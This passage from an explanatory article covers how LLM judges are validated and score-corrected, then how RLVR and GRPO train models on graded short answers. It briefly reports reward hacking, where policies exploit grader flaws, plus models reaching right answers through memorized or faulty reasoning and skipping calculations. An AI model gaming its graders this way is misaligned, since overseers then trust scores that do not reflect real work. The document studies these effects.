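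Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, computed agreement and kappa for 21 judges released between 2024 and 2026. In one of their tests, JudgeBench, the judge must pick which of two answers is objectively correct, so a judge that guesses is right about half the time. GPT-4o agreed with the labels on 66.7% of the items, but its kappa was only 0.31. Kappa was higher for later OpenAI models, at 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. The best judge on this test, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the labels on 95.6% of the items and had a kappa of 0.88.

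The gap was wider on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences. The judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of the pairs, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it, because if chance agreement were one third, as they assume, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Their agreement figures leave out pairs that people called ties, while the kappas apparently include them, so the judges' handling of ties probably explains much of the gap.

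A judge's rank on one of these tests also poorly predicted its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one of preferences and one of correctness. For a benchmark that measures accuracy against a reference, testing the judge on a sample of that benchmark's own answers is more informative than either.

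*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested judges that were given reference answers and marked nine models' responses to 400 TriviaQA questions. On average, human markers matched the majority verdict on 98.5% of the answers, so there was little doubt about the right marks. Llama 3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of the answers, but its chance-corrected agreement (Scott's π) was only 0.59. Judges with a π above 0.8 gave scores within 5 points of the human scores, while some judges with more than 90% raw agreement were more than 10 points off.

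That agreement was presumably an average over several models. On a single set of answers, the judge's score and the human score can't differ by more than the share of answers on which their marks differ. How close the difference comes to that limit depends on the direction of the errors:

judge's score − human score = false positives − false negatives,

with both errors as shares of all answers. For the fire-safety judge, this is 0.9 − 10.8 = −9.9 points, close to the limit of 11.7. If its errors had split evenly between the two kinds, the same 88.3% agreement would have produced the right score.

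A judge can also rank models well without marking individual answers well. In the test by Thakur and colleagues, Mistral 7B and a simple substring test had π values of only 0.66 and 0.64, but they put the nine models in almost the same order as people did (rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.99). Each judge's errors shifted the nine models' scores in much the same way.

The same errors can do more damage when graders are used for other purposes, such as comparing ways of estimating a model's confidence in its answers. Ilia and Aziz compared seven of these methods using various graders. Under the better graders, the method that was best by human marks ranked between first and third on average. Under the worst graders, which included exact match in some of the tests, its average rank was worse than fourth in 9 of 12 settings. They therefore recommend checking both the individual verdicts and the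 final comparison against human marks.

Kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on how many of the answers are correct. Suppose the fire-safety judge kept the same sensitivity and specificity but marked a model with 95% accuracy. Its agreement with people would be 85.6%, not much lower than before. But chance agreement would be 77.8%, so kappa would fall from 0.74 to 0.35. A low kappa on a strong model therefore does not prove that the judge has become worse.

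Youden's J does not have this problem. It is defined as

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

and equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The fire-safety judge has a J of 0.82, whatever the accuracy of the model it marks, as long as its two error rates stay the same. J also determines how reliable a corrected score is.

### Correcting the score

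Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. The formula estimates how many people have a disease from the share who test positive, how often the test misses the disease and how often it gives a false alarm. Here, the judge is the test and the answers it accepts are the positive results.

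The judge accepts some answers that are correct and some that are wrong. Adding the two groups gives its expected raw score:

raw score = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity).

Multiplying this out and collecting the terms that contain the accuracy gives

raw score = accuracy × J + (1 − specificity),

and solving for the accuracy gives

accuracy = (raw score + specificity − 1) / J.

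For the fire-safety judge, with an unrounded specificity of 0.968, this is

(0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / 0.818 = 0.720.

The formula corrects the raw score of 62.1% to 72.0%, which is exactly the share of answers that people accepted. The two match because the error rates come from the same answers. The formula is useful for answers that nobody has marked by hand.

Chae and colleagues report three such scores for GPT-4o: 24.5% with no legal texts, 44.0% with texts found by a search, and 59.0% with the right texts. If the judge's error rates were the same in all three cases, the corrected scores are 26.0%, 49.9% and 68.2%. The correction divides every difference between scores by J, so the benefit of having the right texts grows from 34.5 points to 42.2.

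An imperfect judge can push a score in either direction. When most answers are wrong, it has many chances to accept a wrong one, and the raw score tends to be too high. When most are correct, false negatives matter more and the score tends to be too low. The two errors cancel at an accuracy of

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity),

which is 18% for the fire-safety judge. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the main example in Lee and colleagues, overrates every model with an accuracy below 75% and underrates every model above it. Raw scores therefore make models look more alike than they are.

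Lee and colleagues simulated this judge with 1,000 test answers and 200 human-marked ones, and computed 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true accuracy 95% of the time. The intervals around the corrected scores contained it about that often, but the intervals around the raw scores almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

### How many answers people need to mark

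A corrected score is uncertain because the judge marked only a limited number of answers, and because its sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Let *r* be the raw score, *a* the corrected accuracy, *s* the sensitivity and *t* the specificity. The judge alone marks *n* answers. People also mark a separate sample, in which they find *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ wrong answers. The variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

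[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *a*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *a*)² × *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₀] / J²

and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 times its square root on either side of *a*. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments that improve the interval when the samples are small. Because the formula divides by J², halving J doubles the width of the interval even if nothing else changes.

Suppose people had marked 200 of the 876 fire-safety answers and found the same proportions as in the table, with 144 answers correct and 56 wrong. If the judge's raw score on the other 676 answers was again 62.1%, the corrected accuracy would be 72%, with an interval from about 65% to 79%. More than half of the variance would come from the estimate of sensitivity, because most of the answers are correct. The estimate of specificity would depend on only two false positives, but it would contribute just 5% of the variance.

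The 200 human marks alone would also give 72%, with an interval from about 66% to 78%. In this case, ignoring the judge would be slightly better than correcting its score. The correction helps only if the judge marks many more answers. With an unlimited number, the corrected score's margin would shrink from 7 points to 5.4, compared with 6.2 for the human marks.

Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for this advantage. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85 for the corrected score to have a lower variance than a score based on the same number of human marks, even if the judge marks unlimited answers. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two responses, and none met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier test of preferences, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

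The number of human marks needed depends heavily on the judge and on the score. Lee and colleagues give an example that needs about 200 marks for an interval less than 10 points wide. In that example, the judge has a specificity of 0.7 and the raw score is 30%, which is what a model with no correct answers would get. The corrected accuracy is therefore zero, and the interval is narrow because it cannot extend below zero. With the same judge and a raw score of 50%, their formula requires nearly 900 human marks. In their tests on Chatbot Arena, the average intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

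Developers can make better use of a fixed number of marks by choosing how many correct and wrong answers to include. Lee and colleagues suggest marking about 10 of each first to estimate the judge's error rates roughly, then working out the best split for the rest. For the fire-safety judge, the best split of 200 is about 156 correct answers and 44 wrong ones. But nobody knows which answers are correct until people have marked them, and choosing answers by the judge's verdict biases both error rates unless the developers reweight the sample.

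Strong models make specificity hard to measure. If a model is 95% accurate, a random sample of 200 answers contains only about 10 wrong ones. Developers could add wrong answers from weaker models, but this works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on those models' answers as on the strong model's.

### Comparing two models

If the same assumption held, developers could estimate the judge's error rates from one set of human-marked answers, called a calibration set, and use those rates for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on MMLU-Pro, where the answer key gives each model's true accuracy. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked responses from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final choice and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

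On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 (76.6% against 71.8%). The table shows several estimates of this lead, with 95% intervals. PPI++ is an alternative method that starts from the human score.

| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
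| Corrected with Qwen 2.5's error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw scores ranked the models in the wrong order, and the shared calibration made the error much larger. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Its J was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, so it could barely distinguish correct answers from wrong ones there. The correction did not account for this difference because it used the judge's error rates on Qwen 2.5's answers for both models.

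When two models share the same error rates, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected difference is simply

(raw score of model A − raw score of model B) / J.

With Mistral Large as the judge, this is −12.7 / 0.38, or about −33 points. Since J is positive for any useful judge, a shared calibration cannot change the order of two models. If the raw order is wrong, the correction makes the wrong conclusion look stronger. Using each model's own error rates removes this bias, but Gemma 3's J was so close to zero that the intervals were too wide to be useful.

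PPI++ uses the judge only to adjust the score that people gave:

accuracy = human score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on the other answers − judge's score on the sample).

If the judge scores the other answers higher than the sample, the model probably did a little worse than usual on the sample, so the estimate goes up. The weight λ minimizes the variance. It approaches zero as J does, so a useless judge leaves the human score almost unchanged. In the fire-safety example with 200 human marks, λ would be about 0.54. The margin would be about 4.6 points, which is smaller than with the human marks alone or with the other correction.

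PPI++ ranked the models correctly in biology but overestimated Gemma 3's lead. With twice as many human marks, its estimates were still 14.2 and 13.3 points, and neither interval contained the true value. All the estimates used the same random split between calibration and test questions, so an unlucky split may explain part of this error. Fiedler concludes that no estimator can be trusted much when J is this low.

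Before sharing a calibration set between models, developers can check whether J differs between them. In biology, the difference was 0.29 for one judge and 0.35 for the other, and both intervals excluded zero. But the check can miss a problem. In mathematics, J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, yet the shared calibration put Qwen 2.5 ahead by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded a tie. PPI++ gave differences of less than one point, and its intervals contained the true value.

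PPI++ needs human marks for every model and assumes that the human-marked answers are representative of the rest. Lee and colleagues show that the basic version of the method is biased if the share of correct answers differs between the two sets, for example because the human-marked set is old or deliberately difficult. Their own correction stays unbiased in that case if the judge's error rates are the same on both sets. On a fixed benchmark, developers can draw a random sample from each model's answers, so PPI++ is usually the better choice. Lee and colleagues' correction suits a judge with a high J that marks a changing stream of answers.

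On the fire-safety benchmark, Exaone 3.5 7.8B had a raw score of 47.3% with the right legal texts. Correcting that score with the judge's error rates on GPT-4o's answers would raise it to 53.9%. But the judge might have different error rates on Exaone's answers, and only human marks on those answers could show whether it does.

### Reporting a mixed benchmark

Many benchmarks average exact-match and judged questions into one score. Suppose a model scores 80% on 600 short answers marked by exact match and 62.1% on 400 long answers marked by the fire-safety judge. The average is 72.8%. Correcting only the long answers raises their score to 72.0% and the average to 76.8%. Applying the formula to the average instead would give 85.1%, because it would also correct the 600 short answers, which the judge didn't mark.

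Developers can measure the sensitivity and specificity of exact match in the same way. On Feng and colleagues' 141 answers, its sensitivity was 0.58 and its specificity was 1.00. An exact-match score can therefore be further from the truth than a judge's score, although exact match looks more objective.

Publishing the two parts separately, with the number of questions and the weight of each, lets readers see which grader produced a difference between models. For the judged part, readers need the raw score as well as any corrected one. Fiedler also recommends publishing:

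- the size of the calibration set, and whether models share it
- the sensitivity, specificity and J of the judge, with intervals
- the difference in J between any two models under comparison, also with an interval
- the sources of uncertainty that each interval covers, such as the choice of questions, the human-marked sample or repeated runs of the judge

If J is low or differs clearly between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the estimator with the most favourable result.

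Other researchers can repeat the marking only if they know the judge's exact version, its full prompt and settings, and the rule for handling output that the program could not read. The developers should store every response and verdict with the human marks. These files take up little space and become essential when the judge is no longer available.

### When the judge disappears

Many published scores relied on OpenAI's older GPT-4 models as judges. The forum post *Deprecation notice* reproduces an email from OpenAI telling developers that it would shut down gpt-4-0613, gpt-4-turbo and the first version of GPT-4o (May 2024) on 23 October 2026. By 18 November, OpenAI's page no longer listed these three among its upcoming shutdowns. It listed 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and the two remaining dated versions of GPT-4o (August and November 2024).

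If a paper names its judge only as "GPT-4o", readers therefore can't tell which of three versions it used. Newer judges can also become unavailable. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5.1, which marked JFinBench, on 1 April 2027. It announced this on 1 October 2026, the month before the benchmark's paper came out.

The published scores remain after a shutdown, but researchers can no longer mark new models in the same way. (OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated access.) Switching to a new judge can change the scores even if the models' answers stay the same. Suppose the fire-safety judge's replacement has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. On answers with a true accuracy of 72%, its expected raw score is

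0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.10 = 0.712.

Correcting for each judge's errors gives a score of 72.0% with both the old judge and the new one. Without the correction, the model would seem to have improved by 9 points, because the old judge gave it 62.1%.

To make that correction, the developers need the stored answers and human marks. They run the new judge on the same human-marked answers to measure its sensitivity and specificity, which, as Fiedler points out, requires no new human marks. They can then have the new judge mark all the stored answers, so that old and new models have scores from the same judge. If they kept only the scores, they would have to collect the answers again, and some of the tested models may have been shut down too.

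If a judge has open weights, researchers can keep a copy and avoid a forced shutdown. A model that runs only on a company's servers may also change before it is shut down, and Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update such models without announcing it. Rerunning the judge on the human-marked sample from time to time would show whether its error rates have changed.

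## Using short answers as a training reward

A grader that marks short answers can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces an output and receives a number called a reward. Training then makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The reward often comes from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that network with a grader that compares the final answer with a known solution or, for programming tasks, runs the code on test cases.

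### From marks to an update

Take the earlier question about the train, with the reference answer "36 minutes". One round of training on it has five steps:

1. The policy writes several responses, say eight. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
2. As on a benchmark, a program extracts the final answer from each response, often from a box.
3. The grader marks each answer 1 or 0.
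4. The program turns the eight marks into advantages, which measure how each response did compared with the others.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

The next round uses new questions and the updated policy. Nobody has to write out a solution for the policy to imitate, so a large set of questions with short answers is enough.

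The usual method for the last two steps is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It defines the advantage as

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares each reward with the prediction of a second network, which is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO compares it with the group's mean reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

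With eight responses and marks of 1 or 0, the advantages depend only on how many responses earn a reward.

| Rewarded responses | Advantage of each rewarded response | Advantage of each other response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If only one of the eight responses earns a reward, the mean is 1/8 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so that response's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.354 = 2.47. (This standard deviation divides by 7; dividing by 8 would give an advantage of 2.65.) If six responses earn a reward, each gets an advantage of only 0.54. A rare success therefore counts for much more than a routine one. If all eight marks are the same, each equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. This is why questions that are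 far too easy or far too hard waste computation.

In the update, every token of a response gets that response's advantage. The algorithm compares each token's new probability with its old one and maximizes

min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage),

where the ratio is the new probability divided by the old, and the clipped ratio can't leave a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token with a positive advantage is 1.2 times as likely as before, the policy gains nothing more by raising it further. This clipping keeps one batch of responses from changing the policy too much. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model.

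### What one wrong mark does

Suppose all eight responses to a hard question are wrong. If the grader rejects all eight, the group has no effect on training. If it accepts one by mistake, that response gets an advantage of 2.47 and the other seven get −0.35. A lone correct response would also get 2.47, the largest advantage possible in a group of eight, so the mistake trains the model towards a wrong answer as strongly as it would have been trained towards a correct one.

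The same mistake has less effect on an easier question. If five responses are correct and the grader also accepts a sixth, wrong one, all six get an advantage of 0.54, instead of the 0.72 that the five correct ones would have had. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on groups of eight responses, with language models as judges. Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard questions and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. An accepted response to a hard question therefore had about 2.6 times the advantage of an accepted response to an easy one.

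A false negative is less harmful when the rejected response is the only correct one in its group, because the group then has no effect on training. If other responses are also correct, the rejected one gets a negative advantage. A grader that rejects "0.6 hours" would then train the policy to avoid a correct way of writing the answer. This does little harm if the policy soon learns the expected format, but more if the grader rejects answers unpredictably.

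### From Tülu 3 to current models

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave RLVR its name. Earlier work had used the idea only for mathematics. The Tülu developers also applied it to instructions that a program can check, and made it a stage in training a general-purpose model, after training on preferences. They used PPO for this stage, and scores improved on benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without a loss on other tasks.

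The Chinese company DeepSeek then used RLVR on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. For the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company started from a base model, one that had only learned to predict text, and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples. The reward was the sum of two parts with equal weight:

- an accuracy reward for a correct final answer or for code that passes its tests
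- a format reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses each, so 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million marked responses. On the mathematics competition AIME 2024, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew much longer, with more checking and changes of approach, although none of this was part of the reward.

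DeepSeek did not use a neural reward model for these tasks because it had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the policy earns reward through a flaw in the grader without doing the task. Retraining such a model would also have taken more computation and complicated the process.

R1-Zero's rule-based training did little for writing or open questions, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added worked examples and a reward for the share of words in the right language, though the language reward slightly lowered performance. It kept rules for mathematics, code and logic and used reward models for general requests. It added these preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it found that longer use could lead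 to reward hacking.

GRPO and RLVR are separate choices that became common together. GRPO does not require rule-based rewards. *DeepSeekMath* used it with a learned reward model, sampling 64 responses per question.

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls RLVR the standard way to train models to reason at length, with GRPO as the dominant algorithm and DAPO and GSPO as more stable and efficient successors. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standard part of post-training. Both descriptions rely on models whose developers publish their methods. Developers still use RLVR mainly for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. When no rule can check an answer, they often have a judge compare it with a reference.

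### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A final-answer reward doesn't depend on how the policy reached the answer. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so when the answer is right, training makes any false steps more likely too. Multiple choice makes this worse, because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and at least one of eight guesses is right 90% of the time. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) therefore recommends using more options and making the wrong ones more tempting.

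In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), Google researchers read a sample of correct answers to MATH problems and estimated that 8% rested on wrong or incomplete reasoning. At the hardest level, the figure was 30%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) labels 237 written solutions. Of the 154 with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. A plausible claim without proof did not count as false, so a stricter standard would give a higher figure. The error labels are less certain than the marks for answers. Two sets of labels agreed on whether the answer was correct for 95.6% of the solutions, but on whether there was an error for only 79.3%.

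Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted such errors by kind in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a final-answer reward, and four annotators examined its solutions to competition problems. The model tested a rule on a few cases and treated it as general, or divided by *x* without checking that *x* was not zero. Some errors happened to cancel out, in the way that crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct 1/4. In 21 of the 131 cases the annotators classified, the correct result appeared suddenly after steps that did not lead to it, which Mang and colleagues call a miracle step.

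They suspect that the model had memorized many of these answers. When it had to answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely ones for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The test doesn't prove memorization, since a model may also be able to narrow down an answer from the question. In either case, the model can earn the reward without deriving the answer.

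Stronger models also reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. On 32 questions, this happened in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Mang and colleagues had picked questions on which every correct answer from their own model was unsound, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably much lower. The results are also limited to models from 2025.

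Training does not necessarily remove poor reasoning that reaches a correct answer. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to score the reasoning in responses with correct answers. The reasoning was worse on questions that the model had rarely solved at the start, and on the hardest of these it stayed poor throughout training. GRPO also gives a lone correct response its largest advantage on these questions.

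Reasoning can also be irrelevant to the answer without being wrong. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut off the model's reasoning at different points and measured how much this changed the probability of its answer. To test whether the reasoning was enough by itself to reach the answer, they also removed the answer from it and checked whether another model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the same answer with and without seeing the question.

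On 19 of the 40 tasks, the reasoning mattered less after training by the first measure, and on 17 it became less sufficient by the second. On 18 tasks, the final answer hardly depended on the reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well, so these puzzles probably did not need written reasoning. The result is therefore weaker evidence about hard mathematics, and the models were also small.

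Training on a few good worked solutions before RLVR raised both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also raised them and left accuracy unchanged. Mang and colleagues instead rewarded solutions for meeting a rubric written for each problem, which cut miracle steps by 71%. With the rubric reward, at least one of 1,024 attempts had both the right answer and correct reasoning on 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 26.7% with the final-answer reward.

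### The case that reasoning improves anyway

The opposing argument is that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, so a reward for answers favours it indirectly. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a version of this for GRPO. Let *c* be the share of responses with correct reasoning, α the chance that such a response reaches the right answer, and β the same chance for the others. With large groups, the average advantages are

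correct reasoning: (1 − *c*)(α − β) / σ

faulty reasoning: −*c*(α − β) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative.

Suppose 30% of responses reason correctly, 90% of those get the right answer, and 20% of the rest do. The average reward is 0.41, and the average advantage is about +1.00 for responses with sound reasoning and −0.43 for the others. Training should therefore make sound reasoning more common. But about a third of the rewarded responses (14 out of 41) had faulty reasoning, and each of these gets the same advantage of +1.20 as a rewarded response with sound reasoning.

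The proof also treats all faulty reasoning as one group. In this example, a shortcut that reaches the right answer more than 41% of the time has a positive average advantage, so training should make it more common too. Recalling a memorized answer is one such shortcut. The theorem is therefore compatible with the miracle steps, because the reward discourages faulty reasoning only when it usually fails.

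After RLVR, a model is more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but if both models get enough attempts, the original often catches up and solves more problems. Some researchers concluded that RLVR only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the original model's later successes are lucky, with a correct answer but faulty reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, counting an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. The trained model was ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. A smaller language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, even a low rate of false positives can credit a model with problems it never solved by correct reasoning.

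Other results are mixed. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), RLVR made models more precise on probability problems than training on worked examples did, but the 3-billion-parameter models learned to skip a necessary calculation and often just stated an answer. They had usually failed when they attempted the calculation, so they lost little reward by skipping it. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internal signals of arithmetic errors and concluded that RLVR changes a model's outputs but not how it represents those errors internally.

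RLVR probably makes sound reasoning more common when the original model already reaches the right answer fairly often through sound reasoning and can't easily guess or recall it. If the model can easily do either, a correct answer is poor evidence that its reasoning was sound.

### Adding confidence to the reward

A reward of 1 or 0 encourages the model to guess, as the same marking does on a benchmark, and gives it no reason to report how sure it is. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists fewer abstentions and poorly calibrated confidence among the side effects of this kind of training.

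Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the policy state its confidence *q*, from 0 to 1, along with each answer, and changed the reward to

reward = mark − (*q* − mark)²,

where the mark is 1 or 0. The second term is the Brier score. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 costs nothing.

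If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the policy's stated confidence *q* equals *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². For an answer with a 30% chance of being correct, the average reward is 0.09 if the policy states 0.3, but −0.4 if it claims certainty. Since *p*² grows with *p*, the policy also does best by giving its most probable answer, so it gains nothing from answers it knows to be wrong. Damani and colleagues prove this and show that it can fail with the logarithmic score, another common way to score confidence, because that score's penalties have no limit.

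They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, and marked its answers by exact match. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from many questions so that the model often could not be sure of the answer. The table shows accuracy and calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, on HotpotQA and on six benchmarks not used in training.

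| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with the confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers (37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere), as it would if the model claimed near-certainty every time. The model's calibration on HotpotQA was better than before training only because more of its answers were right. Adding the confidence term nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. A good deal of overconfidence remained on unfamiliar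 benchmarks.

The policy learns how likely the grader is to accept its answer, which is not quite how likely the answer is to be right. If exact match rejects many correct answers, the policy will probably learn to state too little confidence in them. The adjusted confidences were similarly too low in the tests by Feng and colleagues.

### Gains from random rewards

Most studies judge a reward by whether benchmark scores rise after training, but Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that this can be misleading. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that many RLVR studies had used, with GRPO and five different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

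| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Models from other families, Llama and OLMo, improved little or got worse with random or wrong rewards, though correct rewards generally helped them.

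Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to the Qwen model's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning. It did so in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with random rewards, the share of responses with code rose above 90%. Forcing each response to start with "Let's solve this using Python" produced some of the gain without any training, adding 15.0 points. When the researchers gave the reward for boxed answers only to responses without Python, the gain from that reward disappeared.

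Wrong reference answers may have helped because they were often close to the right ones, or because the model still had to give a clear final answer to match them. The benefit of random rewards is harder to explain, because their average advantage is zero for every kind of response. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which limits how far training pushes a token's probability from its old value. If the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old value, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the upper limit, but training stops pushing it down at 0.72. For a token with a probability of 0.1, both limits apply, at 0.12 and 0.08. Random rewards could therefore favour what the model was already likely to write, which for this model included useful code. Without clipping, random rewards gave no consistent gain, although single runs still rose or fell by chance.

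Replies have questioned this account. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are and carries no useful information. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving memorized answers. There is good evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, it could complete 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The review leaves the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

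Memorized problems can't easily explain all of these gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an early version of OLMo 2 on strings of random tokens instead of questions, with rewards decided by coin toss. The OLMo 2 family had not benefited before. This time, as long as the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The models can't have learned mathematics from random tokens, so the training must have made them use abilities they already had. Whether a model benefits may depend on its stage of training as much as on its family.

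Shao and colleagues also changed their emphasis. In the first version of their paper, they suggested that RLVR brings out useful reasoning from earlier training. In the revised abstract, from February 2026, they warn that large gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

A rise in a benchmark score can therefore come from a better format, a habit the model already had, or memory of the test. The starting score may also be misleadingly low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same group, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4%. To find out what a reward contributes, researchers need to repeat the training with random marks and with a format reward, start from the best prompt they can find, and use several model families. They also need questions written after the models' training data was collected.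 AIME 2025 meets that condition for the models in *Spurious Rewards*. On that test, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

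## Reward hacking under rule-based graders and judges

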